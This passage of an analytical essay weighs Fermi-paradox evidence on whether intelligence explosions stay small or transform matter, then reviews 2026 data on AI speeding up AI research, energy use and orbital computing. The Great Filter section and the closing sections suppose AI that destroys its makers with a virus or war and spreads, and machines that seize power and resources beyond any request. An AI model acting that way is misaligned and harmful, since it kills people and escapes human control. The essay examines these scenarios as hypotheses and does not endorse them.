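The chances of silence are only illustrative. With these numbers, silence nearly rules out common matter-transforming explosions but leaves the other two hypotheses almost equally likely. It can't show that explosions are lean, because an empty universe would look the same.

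More searches of the same kind would only slowly distinguish "common and lean" from "rare". If each new search had an independent 2% chance of noticing a lean explosion, it would take about 34 failures to halve the odds of "common and lean" against "rare". The starting probabilities matter too. Someone who began 80% sure that explosions were common and matter-transforming, and split the other 20% equally between the other two hypotheses, would still give the first about 17% after finding the sky silent.

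### Why fast expanders are hard to see coming

The possibility that machines spread at nearly the speed of light complicates the figure of 0.05. They would then arrive soon after the first light from their home, leaving little time for anyone to see them coming.

Suppose that space doesn't expand, that expanding civilizations arise at the same average rate everywhere, and that each spreads in all directions at speed v. Take those that began a time t ago. Light has reached us from any within a distance ct, where c is the speed of light, but machines have reached us only from those within vt. The share whose machines are already here is the ratio of the volumes of two spheres:

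$$\frac{\tfrac43\pi(vt)^3}{\tfrac43\pi(ct)^3}=\left(\frac vc\right)^3.$$

The time t cancels out, so the same share holds for all past origins combined, even if the rate has changed over time. We could see the remaining share, 1 − (v/c)<sup>3</sup>, coming.

Suppose that, on average, three expanding civilizations have arisen close enough for their light to have reached us. The chance that there are none is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05, as in the first table. This is the chance that no machines have reached us multiplied by the chance that none are visible on their way. But if machines that take over a galaxy prevent new civilizations from arising there, everyone who sees a silent sky lives somewhere the machines haven't reached. If we take that as given, only the chance that none are visible on their way counts as evidence.

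| Speed of expansion | Share already here | Share we could see coming | Chance of silence, given that none has arrived | Probability of "common and matter-transforming" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 12.5% | 87.5% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.9c | 73% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| 0.99c | 97% | 3% | 91% | 32% |

At 99% of the speed of light, silence hardly changes the probabilities at all.

The calculation applies across billions of light-years. Within our own Galaxy, machines travelling at just 1% of the speed of light could cross from one side to the other in a thousandth of the Galaxy's age, so they would already have reached us unless they started very recently. Our untouched surroundings suggest that galaxy-filling explosions are very rare in any one galaxy, but they could still be common across the universe.

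### What changes in an expanding universe

*Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) shows that the cubic formula still holds in an expanding universe. Expansion stretches the paths of light and machines alike, so machines that keep a constant speed v relative to the galaxies around them still cover v/c of the distance that light covers, after correcting for the expansion. A coasting spacecraft would gradually slow down relative to the galaxies it passed, but machines that stop to build new probes can launch them at full speed.

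Olson also relates what we can see to how much of the universe is already occupied. If h is the occupied share, the chance that someone in an untouched galaxy can see at least one expanding civilization is

$$1-(1-h)^{(c/v)^3-1}.$$

If half the universe were occupied, this chance would be 99% for expansion at 0.5c, 23% at 0.9c and 2% at 0.99c. He calls the result an "extragalactic Fermi paradox", in which we see nobody in other galaxies even though much of the universe is occupied.

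The machines are even harder to see if there is a delay between their arrival and any visible change. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* considers two cases. In the first, probes travel at half the speed of light and visibly change each region 100 million years after reaching it. About 88% of the universe is now occupied, and the change is visible from almost everywhere. In the second, probes travel at 94% of the speed of light, the delay is 800 million years, and such civilizations arise half as often. About 98.8% of the universe is now occupied, but the change is visible from only 2.5% of the unoccupied part. With the same speed and occupied share but no delay, the formula above gives about 59%. But such a long delay is an extreme assumption, because machines that double every year would need only decades to transform a planetary system.

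Distance is a more practical problem. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, examined 81 scenarios and found that in nearly all the plausible ones, the nearest visible galaxy-filling civilization would be at a cosmological distance. He also found that astronomers would be more likely to see a cluster of altered galaxies than a single one, because a civilization able to fill its own galaxy could probably reach others.

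Most searches have covered much nearer galaxies. If astronomers would so far have noticed only a tenth of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us, the chance of seeing none rises from 7% to 77% for civilizations expanding at half the speed of light. Nobody has established the true fraction. Olson and Ord (2021) leave it open in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, although their conclusions about speed depend on it. The silence so far is therefore weaker evidence than silence in a complete survey would be.

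### Grabby aliens

The sky could be silent even if expanding civilizations already held nearly half the universe, according to Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilization "loud" if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the regions it controls. Their model of these civilizations, which they also call "grabby", has three parameters: how often they arise, how steeply the chance of one arising increases with time, and how fast they expand.

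The second parameter comes from the idea that evolution must complete several very unlikely steps to produce a technological species. With n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. If there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Biologists use the same formula for cancer, where a cell typically has to acquire six or seven rare mutations.

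Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the Earth's history. If evolution had about 5.4 billion years available and all n steps took place here, the average gap before each step, and after the last one, should be 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests n is about 12. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests n is about 4. Two gaps from one planet are very little data, and the team considers values from 3 to 12 plausible, with 6 as the middle estimate. Using one value of n to represent conditions across whole galaxies is a further approximation.

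If n is 6, humanity looks surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some around 2,000 times longer, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1% of advanced life to appear. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we are among about the first 11%.

Loud aliens would explain why we arose so early, because if they will soon occupy everything, a civilization like ours has to arise before then or not at all. An intelligence explosion that leaves almost no trace would not explain it, because other planets would still be free to produce life later. If our early arrival really is a puzzle, it is evidence for matter-transforming explosions somewhere in the universe, even though we see none.

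The team then uses our date in cosmic history to estimate how often loud civilizations arise, and the silent sky to estimate how fast they expand. If they expanded at less than about a third of the speed of light, we would probably see regions under their control that looked far larger than the full Moon. The team concludes that they expand at more than half the speed of light and now control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

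If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, the model also limits how common quiet ones can be. Loud civilizations are so thinly spread that quiet ones would have to outnumber them enormously for even one other quiet civilization to have existed near us.

| What we would expect | Quiet civilizations needed for each loud one |
|---|---|
| One quiet civilization active somewhere along our past light cone (the places and times from which light is reaching us now) | More than 1,000 |
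| One that has ever existed in our Galaxy | More than 10,000 |
| One active in our Galaxy now | More than 10 million |

The first and last figures assume a quiet civilization lasts a million years. If explosions lasted only ten years, the last figure would rise to about a trillion.

This weakens the case for "common and lean" if common means that others have occurred in our Galaxy. If one civilization in 100 becomes loud, the expected number of other civilizations that have ever existed in it is only about 0.01. For lean explosions to be common in the Galaxy, fewer than about one civilization in 10,000 could become loud, so whatever keeps explosions small has to work almost every time.

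Ivliev objects that the model assumes expansion is visible. If machines usually spread quietly, the absence of a visible frontier is much weaker evidence about whether anyone is expanding. The model does allow for changes to occupied regions that are too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case astronomers might find long circular arcs in the sky where those regions end. But if the machines also let new civilizations arise among them, their spread sets no deadline for civilizations to appear, and the model no longer explains why we appeared so early.

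The conclusion depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can produce advanced life. If they almost never do, humanity is not so early. Hanson and colleagues reply that these planets would have to be nearly ruled out, not just somewhat less suitable, to undermine the conclusion. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether life has ever arisen on such a planet.

### Could AI be the Great Filter?

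Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for lifeless matter to lead to a lasting civilization that spreads visibly. The filter may lie mostly in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins. If it lies in our future, something stops almost every civilization that reaches our stage, and AI is an obvious candidate.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, and others have argued that an AI that expands visibly can't be the filter, because although it may destroy its makers, it then spreads in their place. Suppose that 100 civilizations reach our stage, and that without dangerous AI, half of them would expand. If AI instead destroys 90 of them and expands in their place, and half of the remaining ten also expand, there are 95 expanders instead of 50. Similarly, Olson argues that even if most advanced species have no worldly ambitions, accidents with badly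 designed superintelligences could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

The argument doesn't show that AI is safe. An AI that kills its makers and then breaks down, or has no use for more matter, could still be part of the Great Filter. Silence is also weak evidence against AI that expands at nearly the speed of light, because we would seldom see it before it reached us.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI ends most technological civilizations within 100 to 200 years. AI that controls weapons might start a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its AI. Or a superintelligence might decide that biological beings use too many resources and release a deadly virus. He expects this to happen before a civilization settles other planets, because AI improves much faster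 than spaceflight.

To estimate how many civilizations we could hear by radio, he uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by the chances of life, intelligence and technology, and by how long a civilization transmits. With optimistic values,

$$N\approx0.01\,L,$$

where N is the number transmitting in the Galaxy at one time and L is how many years each of them lasts. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is only 1 or 2, which fits the failure of radio searches.

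The silence fits with civilizations dying early, but it is not much evidence that they do. If civilizations lasted 10,000 years, there would be about 100 of them, and radio searches might well have missed those too. Garrett points out that today's radio telescopes can watch only a very small part of the sky at once. He also notes that biologists give much lower chances for life and intelligence. If they are right, early death isn't needed to explain the silence.

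The larger problem is that the machines could outlive their makers. Garrett's optimistic values imply one new civilization per century, or about 100 million over ten billion years. If one in a million produced an AI that survived and spread, there would have been about 100 such AIs, and any early one would have filled the Galaxy long ago. A nuclear war might destroy the machines too, but the virus leaves the superintelligence alive, and Garrett agrees that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space. The absence of civilizations that span whole galaxies does support a filter of some kind, as he argues, but his explanation works only if nearly every AI also dies or stays small.

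Others find the silence reassuring. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a forum post, argues that unless we are unique, something must limit a civilization's growth before it expands by another factor of 100,000 to 10 million. That limit might be self-destruction, but this would be a different outcome from an indifferent AI consuming resources without end.

This argument depends mostly on the qualification "unless we are unique". If intelligence explosions are rare, we can't infer from the silence what one here would do. Suppose the chance that an explosion here would transform matter is 50% under the "rare" hypothesis, 100% under "common and matter-transforming", and 0% under "common and lean".

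| Assumptions | Chance that an explosion here transforms matter, before silence | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting probabilities, chances of silence as in the first table | 50% | 27% |
| The same, but 90% sure at the start that explosions are rare, with the rest split equally | 50% | 48% |
| Equal starting probabilities, expansion at 0.99c, our untouched position taken as given | 50% | 49% |

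The silence is somewhat reassuring in the first case and hardly at all in the other two.

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

The last row of that table takes our untouched position as given, and philosophers disagree about whether we should. Two rules for this kind of reasoning are popular. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from a group of observers who actually exist, such as all civilizations at our stage. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked from all the observers who might have existed, which makes a universe more probable the more observers it contains in your situation.

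The puzzle about our early date arises most naturally from the self-sampling assumption, which treats humanity as a random member of all advanced life. Under the self-indication assumption, there is little to explain, because civilizations that arise trillions of years from now don't change how many find themselves where we are today. Part of the case for loud aliens therefore rests on a disputed rule of reasoning.

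The self-indication assumption leads to a different prediction. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, calculates the chance that we could see at least one expanding civilization. Let N now be the average number of expanding civilizations whose light has reached a place like ours.

1. Nobody knows N even roughly, so he gives every power of ten the same starting probability, which makes the weight on each value proportional to 1/N.
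2. Expanding civilizations were once like ours, so a universe with more of them should also contain more civilizations at our stage. The self-indication assumption multiplies the weight by N, which cancels the 1/N.
3. If N is too high, few places remain untouched. With speeds measured in units of the speed of light, this multiplies the weight by e<sup>−Nv³</sup>.
4. For a given N, the chance of seeing no expanding civilization from an untouched place is e<sup>−N(1−v³)</sup>.

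Averaging over N gives

$$P(\text{none visible})=\int_0^\infty v^3e^{-Nv^3}\,e^{-N(1-v^3)}\,dN=v^3.$$

The chance of seeing at least one is therefore 1 − v<sup>3</sup>, which is above 50% if expansion is slower than about 0.8c. If expansion happens at half the speed of light, a complete survey would have only a 12.5% chance of finding nothing, so silence would be surprising.

Olson and Ord extend this to the expansion speed v and the chance q that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand between galaxies. Slow or unlikely expansion leaves more untouched galaxies for civilizations like ours, so under the self-indication assumption we divide the probability of each speed by v<sup>3</sup> and the probability of each value of q by q. Someone who thought maximum speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely would become 99.9% sure of the lower one. If they also thought q was equally likely to be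 50% or 0.5%, they would become 99% sure of the lower value.

A complete survey that found nothing would exactly cancel the shift in v but leave the shift in q unchanged. Olson and Ord conclude that the self-indication assumption raises the estimate of every independent risk that might stop a civilization like ours. They mention that Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from a different model, in which our Galaxy is full of civilizations at our stage and the silence means something later stops them.

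An AI that destroys its makers and expands is an exception. It counts towards q, because the model includes expansion by either a civilization or its AI. A low q therefore makes this disaster less likely and raises the probability of extinction without a successor, a lean explosion or a decision not to expand.

Suppose the two hypotheses on which explosions are common, lean and matter-transforming, each imply a million times as many civilizations at our stage as the "rare" hypothesis does. The self-indication assumption then makes the "rare" hypothesis negligible, leaving about 95% for lean explosions and 5% for matter-transforming ones. But explosions could also be rare because many civilizations reach our stage and die before they build advanced AI. The self-indication assumption would favour this possibility just as strongly as lean explosions, so it doesn't show that explosions are lean.

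Such confidence is a reason for suspicion. In a well-known thought experiment, a presumptuous philosopher uses the self-indication assumption to keep betting that life is plentiful, even as experimental evidence against this accumulates. Olson calls the assumption the weakest link in his own argument. The self-sampling assumption is also problematic, because its answers depend on which group of observers you choose.

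Spaceflight could partly test this reasoning. Olson and Ord say that if the self-indication assumption is right, projects to send tiny probes to nearby stars at 20% of the speed of light should run into unexpected trouble. If much higher speeds proved practical, that would be evidence against their prediction about speed and against the raised risk that follows from the same reasoning.

### What would separate rare from lean?

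Longer searches for Dyson spheres would mostly test whether intelligence explosions transform matter on a large scale. To tell whether explosions are rare, or common but leave little trace, astronomers need to find out how often life and technology arise.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) discusses Bostrom's argument that if we found even primitive or extinct life nearby, such as on Mars, and the sky stayed silent, this would suggest that the Great Filter comes after life begins. That life would need to have begun independently of life on Earth, since meteorites could have carried microbes between Mars and Earth.

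Finding life on many planets would settle only part of the question, because intelligence could still be the rare step. Suppose that if explosions are rare, there is an even chance that the reason is the rarity of life itself. Suppose also that a survey has a 90% chance of finding life on many planets if life is common, and a 1% chance if it is rare. Finding it would then move "common and lean" from about as likely as "rare" to roughly twice as likely. *Fermi and Lotka* suggests another possibility, that life faces no single barrier but has to survive a long series of ordinary dangers. If there were ten dangers and life had a one-in-ten chance of surviving each, only one living world in ten billion would get through them all.

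If astronomers instead showed that none of 100 planets much like the early Earth had life, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such planets have life. This would favour the view that life is rare, especially if later surveys pushed the limit much lower.

Finding technological civilizations without megastructures would be far stronger evidence than a silent sky. Suppose a survey implied that 1,000 such civilizations exist in the Galaxy now and each lasts about 10,000 years. A new one would then arise about every ten years, or a billion over ten billion years. Since none has visibly filled the Galaxy, each civilization's chance of doing so would have to be tiny, unless an early one was preventing the rest.

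Such a discovery still wouldn't show that their intelligence explosions were lean, because they might have died out before having one. Astronomers would need signs that some had built very advanced machines and then carried on using little energy. An old probe in the Solar System would be one. Ivliev cites a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for alien artefacts in pictures of the Moon. A single confirmed artefact would prove that someone else had built technology. If it were a working machine millions of years old, with no sign that its makers had rebuilt any stars, "common and lean" would become much more likely relative to "rare".

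## What would show which way AI growth on Earth is going?

Astronomers may never find such a machine, but people can directly measure the chips, power supply and factories behind AI's growth on Earth. By early November 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, but that research still depended on humans, and nobody had shown that the speed-up could sustain itself. An intelligence explosion may have been starting, but the evidence fell well short of showing it.

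### How far has the feedback loop got?

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the models' test scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR thinks AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

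METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI causing progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's interval includes a speed-up that large, but also smaller ones.

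Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measures show AI doing more of their research work, with people still in charge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale on which an AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a brief instruction, under human oversight. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, but no area was fully autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

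Original research is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique.

### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition is

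$$\rho\times g\times6.5>1.$$

Here g is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of capability, ρ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and 6.5 is the number of capability points gained when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. Their product is the number of new points that each point helps to produce.

Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set ρ to 1. Each point must then raise research effort by about 15% to lead to another full point. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and over that period Anthropic engineers came to estimate that AI multiplied their productivity by four. That is about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate. Each point would then help to produce only about 0.6 of another, so the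 effect of any one improvement would eventually die away.

That conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency is rising tenfold a year across all stages of development. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. If research effort were growing tenfold instead, the threshold would rise to about 32%. The productivity figure is also out of date. Anthropic staff using its best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model. A doubling would fall below the 15% threshold only if the newer model scored at least five points more. But when staff become more productive at their own tasks, total research effort doesn't increase by the same amount, because research also needs computing power.

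In a research note for METR (2026), two team members say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". The speed-up at Anthropic could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing used in training, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing needed would fall only to 50.5% of what it was. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

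### Efficiency and total use are rising together

The efficiency figures alone would suggest an intelligence explosion that uses few physical resources. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, which implies roughly three working years in total. Six AI models that tried to improve on an already highly optimised version made only small contributions.

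AI has also become cheaper to use, and its hardware more energy-efficient. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. According to Nvidia's specifications, its main AI chip performed about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule in 2020 and 2.25 trillion in the generation announced in 2024, or about 30% more each year.

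Yet the total footprint has grown as well.

| Measure | Recent change |
|---|---|
| Computing needed to train a model to a fixed level | Falls to about a third each year |
| Operations per joule on leading chips | Rise about 1.3-fold a year |
| World's total AI computing capacity | Rises about 3.3-fold a year |
| Electricity used by all data centres | Rose from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 485 in 2025, or 17% |

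The last two rows can both be right because data centres also run e-mail, banking and video, so a modest rise in their total electricity use can hide rapid growth in AI's part. If AI capacity grew 3.3-fold while chips became 1.3 times as efficient, AI's electricity use grew about 2.5-fold. If the other uses had stayed level, AI would have used about 47 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 117 in 2025, though this is only a rough inference. Four more years at that pace would bring AI alone to about 4,600 terawatt-hours, a seventh of the electricity the world now generates.

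AI's physical footprint is still small by planetary standards. The world's data centres draw a combined average of 55 gigawatts, less than a third of 1% of humanity's energy use. Some planned growth has also been blocked. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The rebound effect

Cheaper computing can increase total energy use, because people find more uses for computers. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this rebound effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had made Britain burn more coal.

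Suppose the price of computing falls in step with the energy it needs. If a 1% fall in price raises use by ε%, total energy use F depends on the energy per operation, e, as follows:

$$F\propto e^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

Greater efficiency reduces total energy use if ε is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1. The table shows what happens when computers become ten times as efficient.

| ε | Computing done | Total energy used |
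|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | One-tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | About one-third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Rebound doesn't always cause a large rise in energy use. Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that the work done in the world's data centres had grown about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had risen only 6%, because efficiency and better management had almost kept pace with demand.

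Today's figures don't give a value for ε either. AI's energy use is rising partly because AI can now do things it previously couldn't do at any price. In addition, Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment, so the number of chips they buy reflects what investors expect as well as what customers want today.

### What if machines decided the demand?

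Human customers' demand for computing is limited by the time they have to read answers or watch videos, but demand from AI systems doing research doesn't have that limit. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. It had also reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This qualifies METR's finding about training compute, because a company can speed up research by running more agents as well as by training models on more chips.

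People still set these budgets. If machines set them, the rebound would depend on the machines' goals. A machine with one fixed job has an ε of 0, so better hardware makes it smaller. The proof-checking machine discussed earlier, which balanced its remaining uncertainty against a penalty for each tonne of equipment, has an ε of 0.5. If each tonne did 100 times as much checking, that machine would build a tenth as many tonnes.

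The rebound effect need not persist once machines rather than customers determine demand. But a machine whose goals had no ceiling would use its whole energy budget however efficient it became. If it could also use the results to obtain more power, its footprint could keep growing.

### Plans to put computers in orbit

Ivliev reports that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory called Terafab in March 2026. They aim to make enough AI chips each year to draw one terawatt of power, about 50 times the world's production at the time, and to send roughly 80% of them into orbit. In June, SpaceX presented a satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing and solar panels 70 metres across, designed to orbit at an altitude of about 600 kilometres. It plans a constellation of up to a million of these satellites, which American regulators would have to approve.

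A million such satellites would draw 120 gigawatts, a little over twice what all data centres draw now. SpaceX plans to add about one gigawatt of orbital computing a year by the end of 2027, and about one terawatt a year several years later. Google's plans are much smaller. When it announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test its AI chips in space.

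Chip supply, launch costs, regulators or the economics could stop any of these plans. Even if the plans succeeded, satellites made entirely on Earth could multiply only as fast as factories there could make them. SpaceX's idea of manufacturing on the Moon would be a clearer step towards transforming matter. The company aims to add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing a year this way. After a century at the higher rate, the satellites would draw nearly as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun but intercept only about a billionth of the Sun's light.

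### Observations that would favour each picture

Efficiency should rise under both pictures, so seeing it rise does not help distinguish them. The table lists observations that would be much more likely under one picture than the other, and other possible explanations for them.

| Observation | Which picture it favours | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability keeps rising for three years while AI's power use and stock of chips grow by less than 10% in total | Lean | Governments or local residents have blocked new sites, and building resumes later |
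| Owners retire more computing equipment than they install, and capability still rises | Lean | The work has moved to orbit or to unreported sites |
| Robot output doubles three times in a row, faster each time, from a base of tens of millions a year | Matter-transforming | Demand for a new product is surging and will soon be met |
| Robots build most of the robots, chip plants and power stations that replace or add to their own industry | Matter-transforming | Owners are automating an industry that they intend to keep at a fixed size |
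| Factories beyond Earth make their own chips and machinery from local material | Matter-transforming | Builders want a small, self-sufficient outpost |

The exact thresholds are judgement calls, but setting them beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The robot threshold is high because human workers might make up to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, so fast growth below that level wouldn't show that robots were building robots.

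Flat power use would mean little if capability had also stopped rising. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which shortages of energy or chips slow AI down, but considers this unlikely because it sees no levelling off so far.

The first row of the table is hard to test because the computing available to leading AI companies has kept growing. Past software gains may have depended on that growth. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider,

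$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest another explanation for the past pattern, which is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to larger computers because they expected to have them.

A company could help settle this by giving its AI systems a fixed set of chips for a year and measuring how much the models they train on those chips improve. Steady or accelerating improvement would support a software-led explosion, at least at that scale, and an early plateau would count against one.

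More regular reporting by AI companies would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. To show the physical footprint, companies would also need to publish their total electricity use and the number of chips they add and retire. If a company's total computing tripled while the share used for AI research stayed the same, that research's footprint would triple too.

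### Why the opening phase would not settle the outcome

An intelligence explosion that starts by using a lot of matter and energy could still end up using little. AI companies may need enormous data centres to develop the algorithms and chips that make those data centres unnecessary. Suppose AI used a terawatt, then moved to chips 1,000 times as efficient while the work grew tenfold. It would then need only ten gigawatts. If the work grew 10,000-fold instead, it would need ten terawatts, so an early boom in data centres could come before either outcome.

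The equipment also doesn't last long without continued spending. Servers usually become outdated or fail within a decade, and satellites 600 kilometres up would eventually fall and burn up in the atmosphere if nobody maintained their orbits. Heavy spending shows investors expect growth, but it doesn't commit anyone to replacing the equipment when it wears out.

A software-led start would be equally inconclusive, because better software makes each chip more valuable and could therefore lead to a hardware explosion. If new algorithms let a chip do ten times as much research at the same price, its owner has a reason to buy more chips unless each unit of extra research is worth less than a tenth of what it was before.

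Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model includes this possibility by adding the feedback from better algorithms to the feedback from AI earning money that buys more computing and data. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. Suppose the algorithms contribute 0.6, in line with the rough calculation above, and the economic loops contribute 0.5. The total would be 1.1, so progress would accelerate, but only while AI's earnings kept paying for more computing and data. Nobody has yet measured the economic loops well enough to say whether they are that strong, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger ones to work more slowly.

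*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the length of each turn of the loop would also matter. METR reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Companies can train models in parallel, so these dates don't show that each model helped to build the next, or that the cycle is very short.

What AI systems do after meeting a goal would be more informative about the final outcome. If systems with large budgets and the ability to build more hardware finished their work and released the machines they no longer needed, that would be evidence for a lean explosion. If they kept ordering power stations when nobody had asked for more computing, the case for a matter-transforming explosion would be much stronger.
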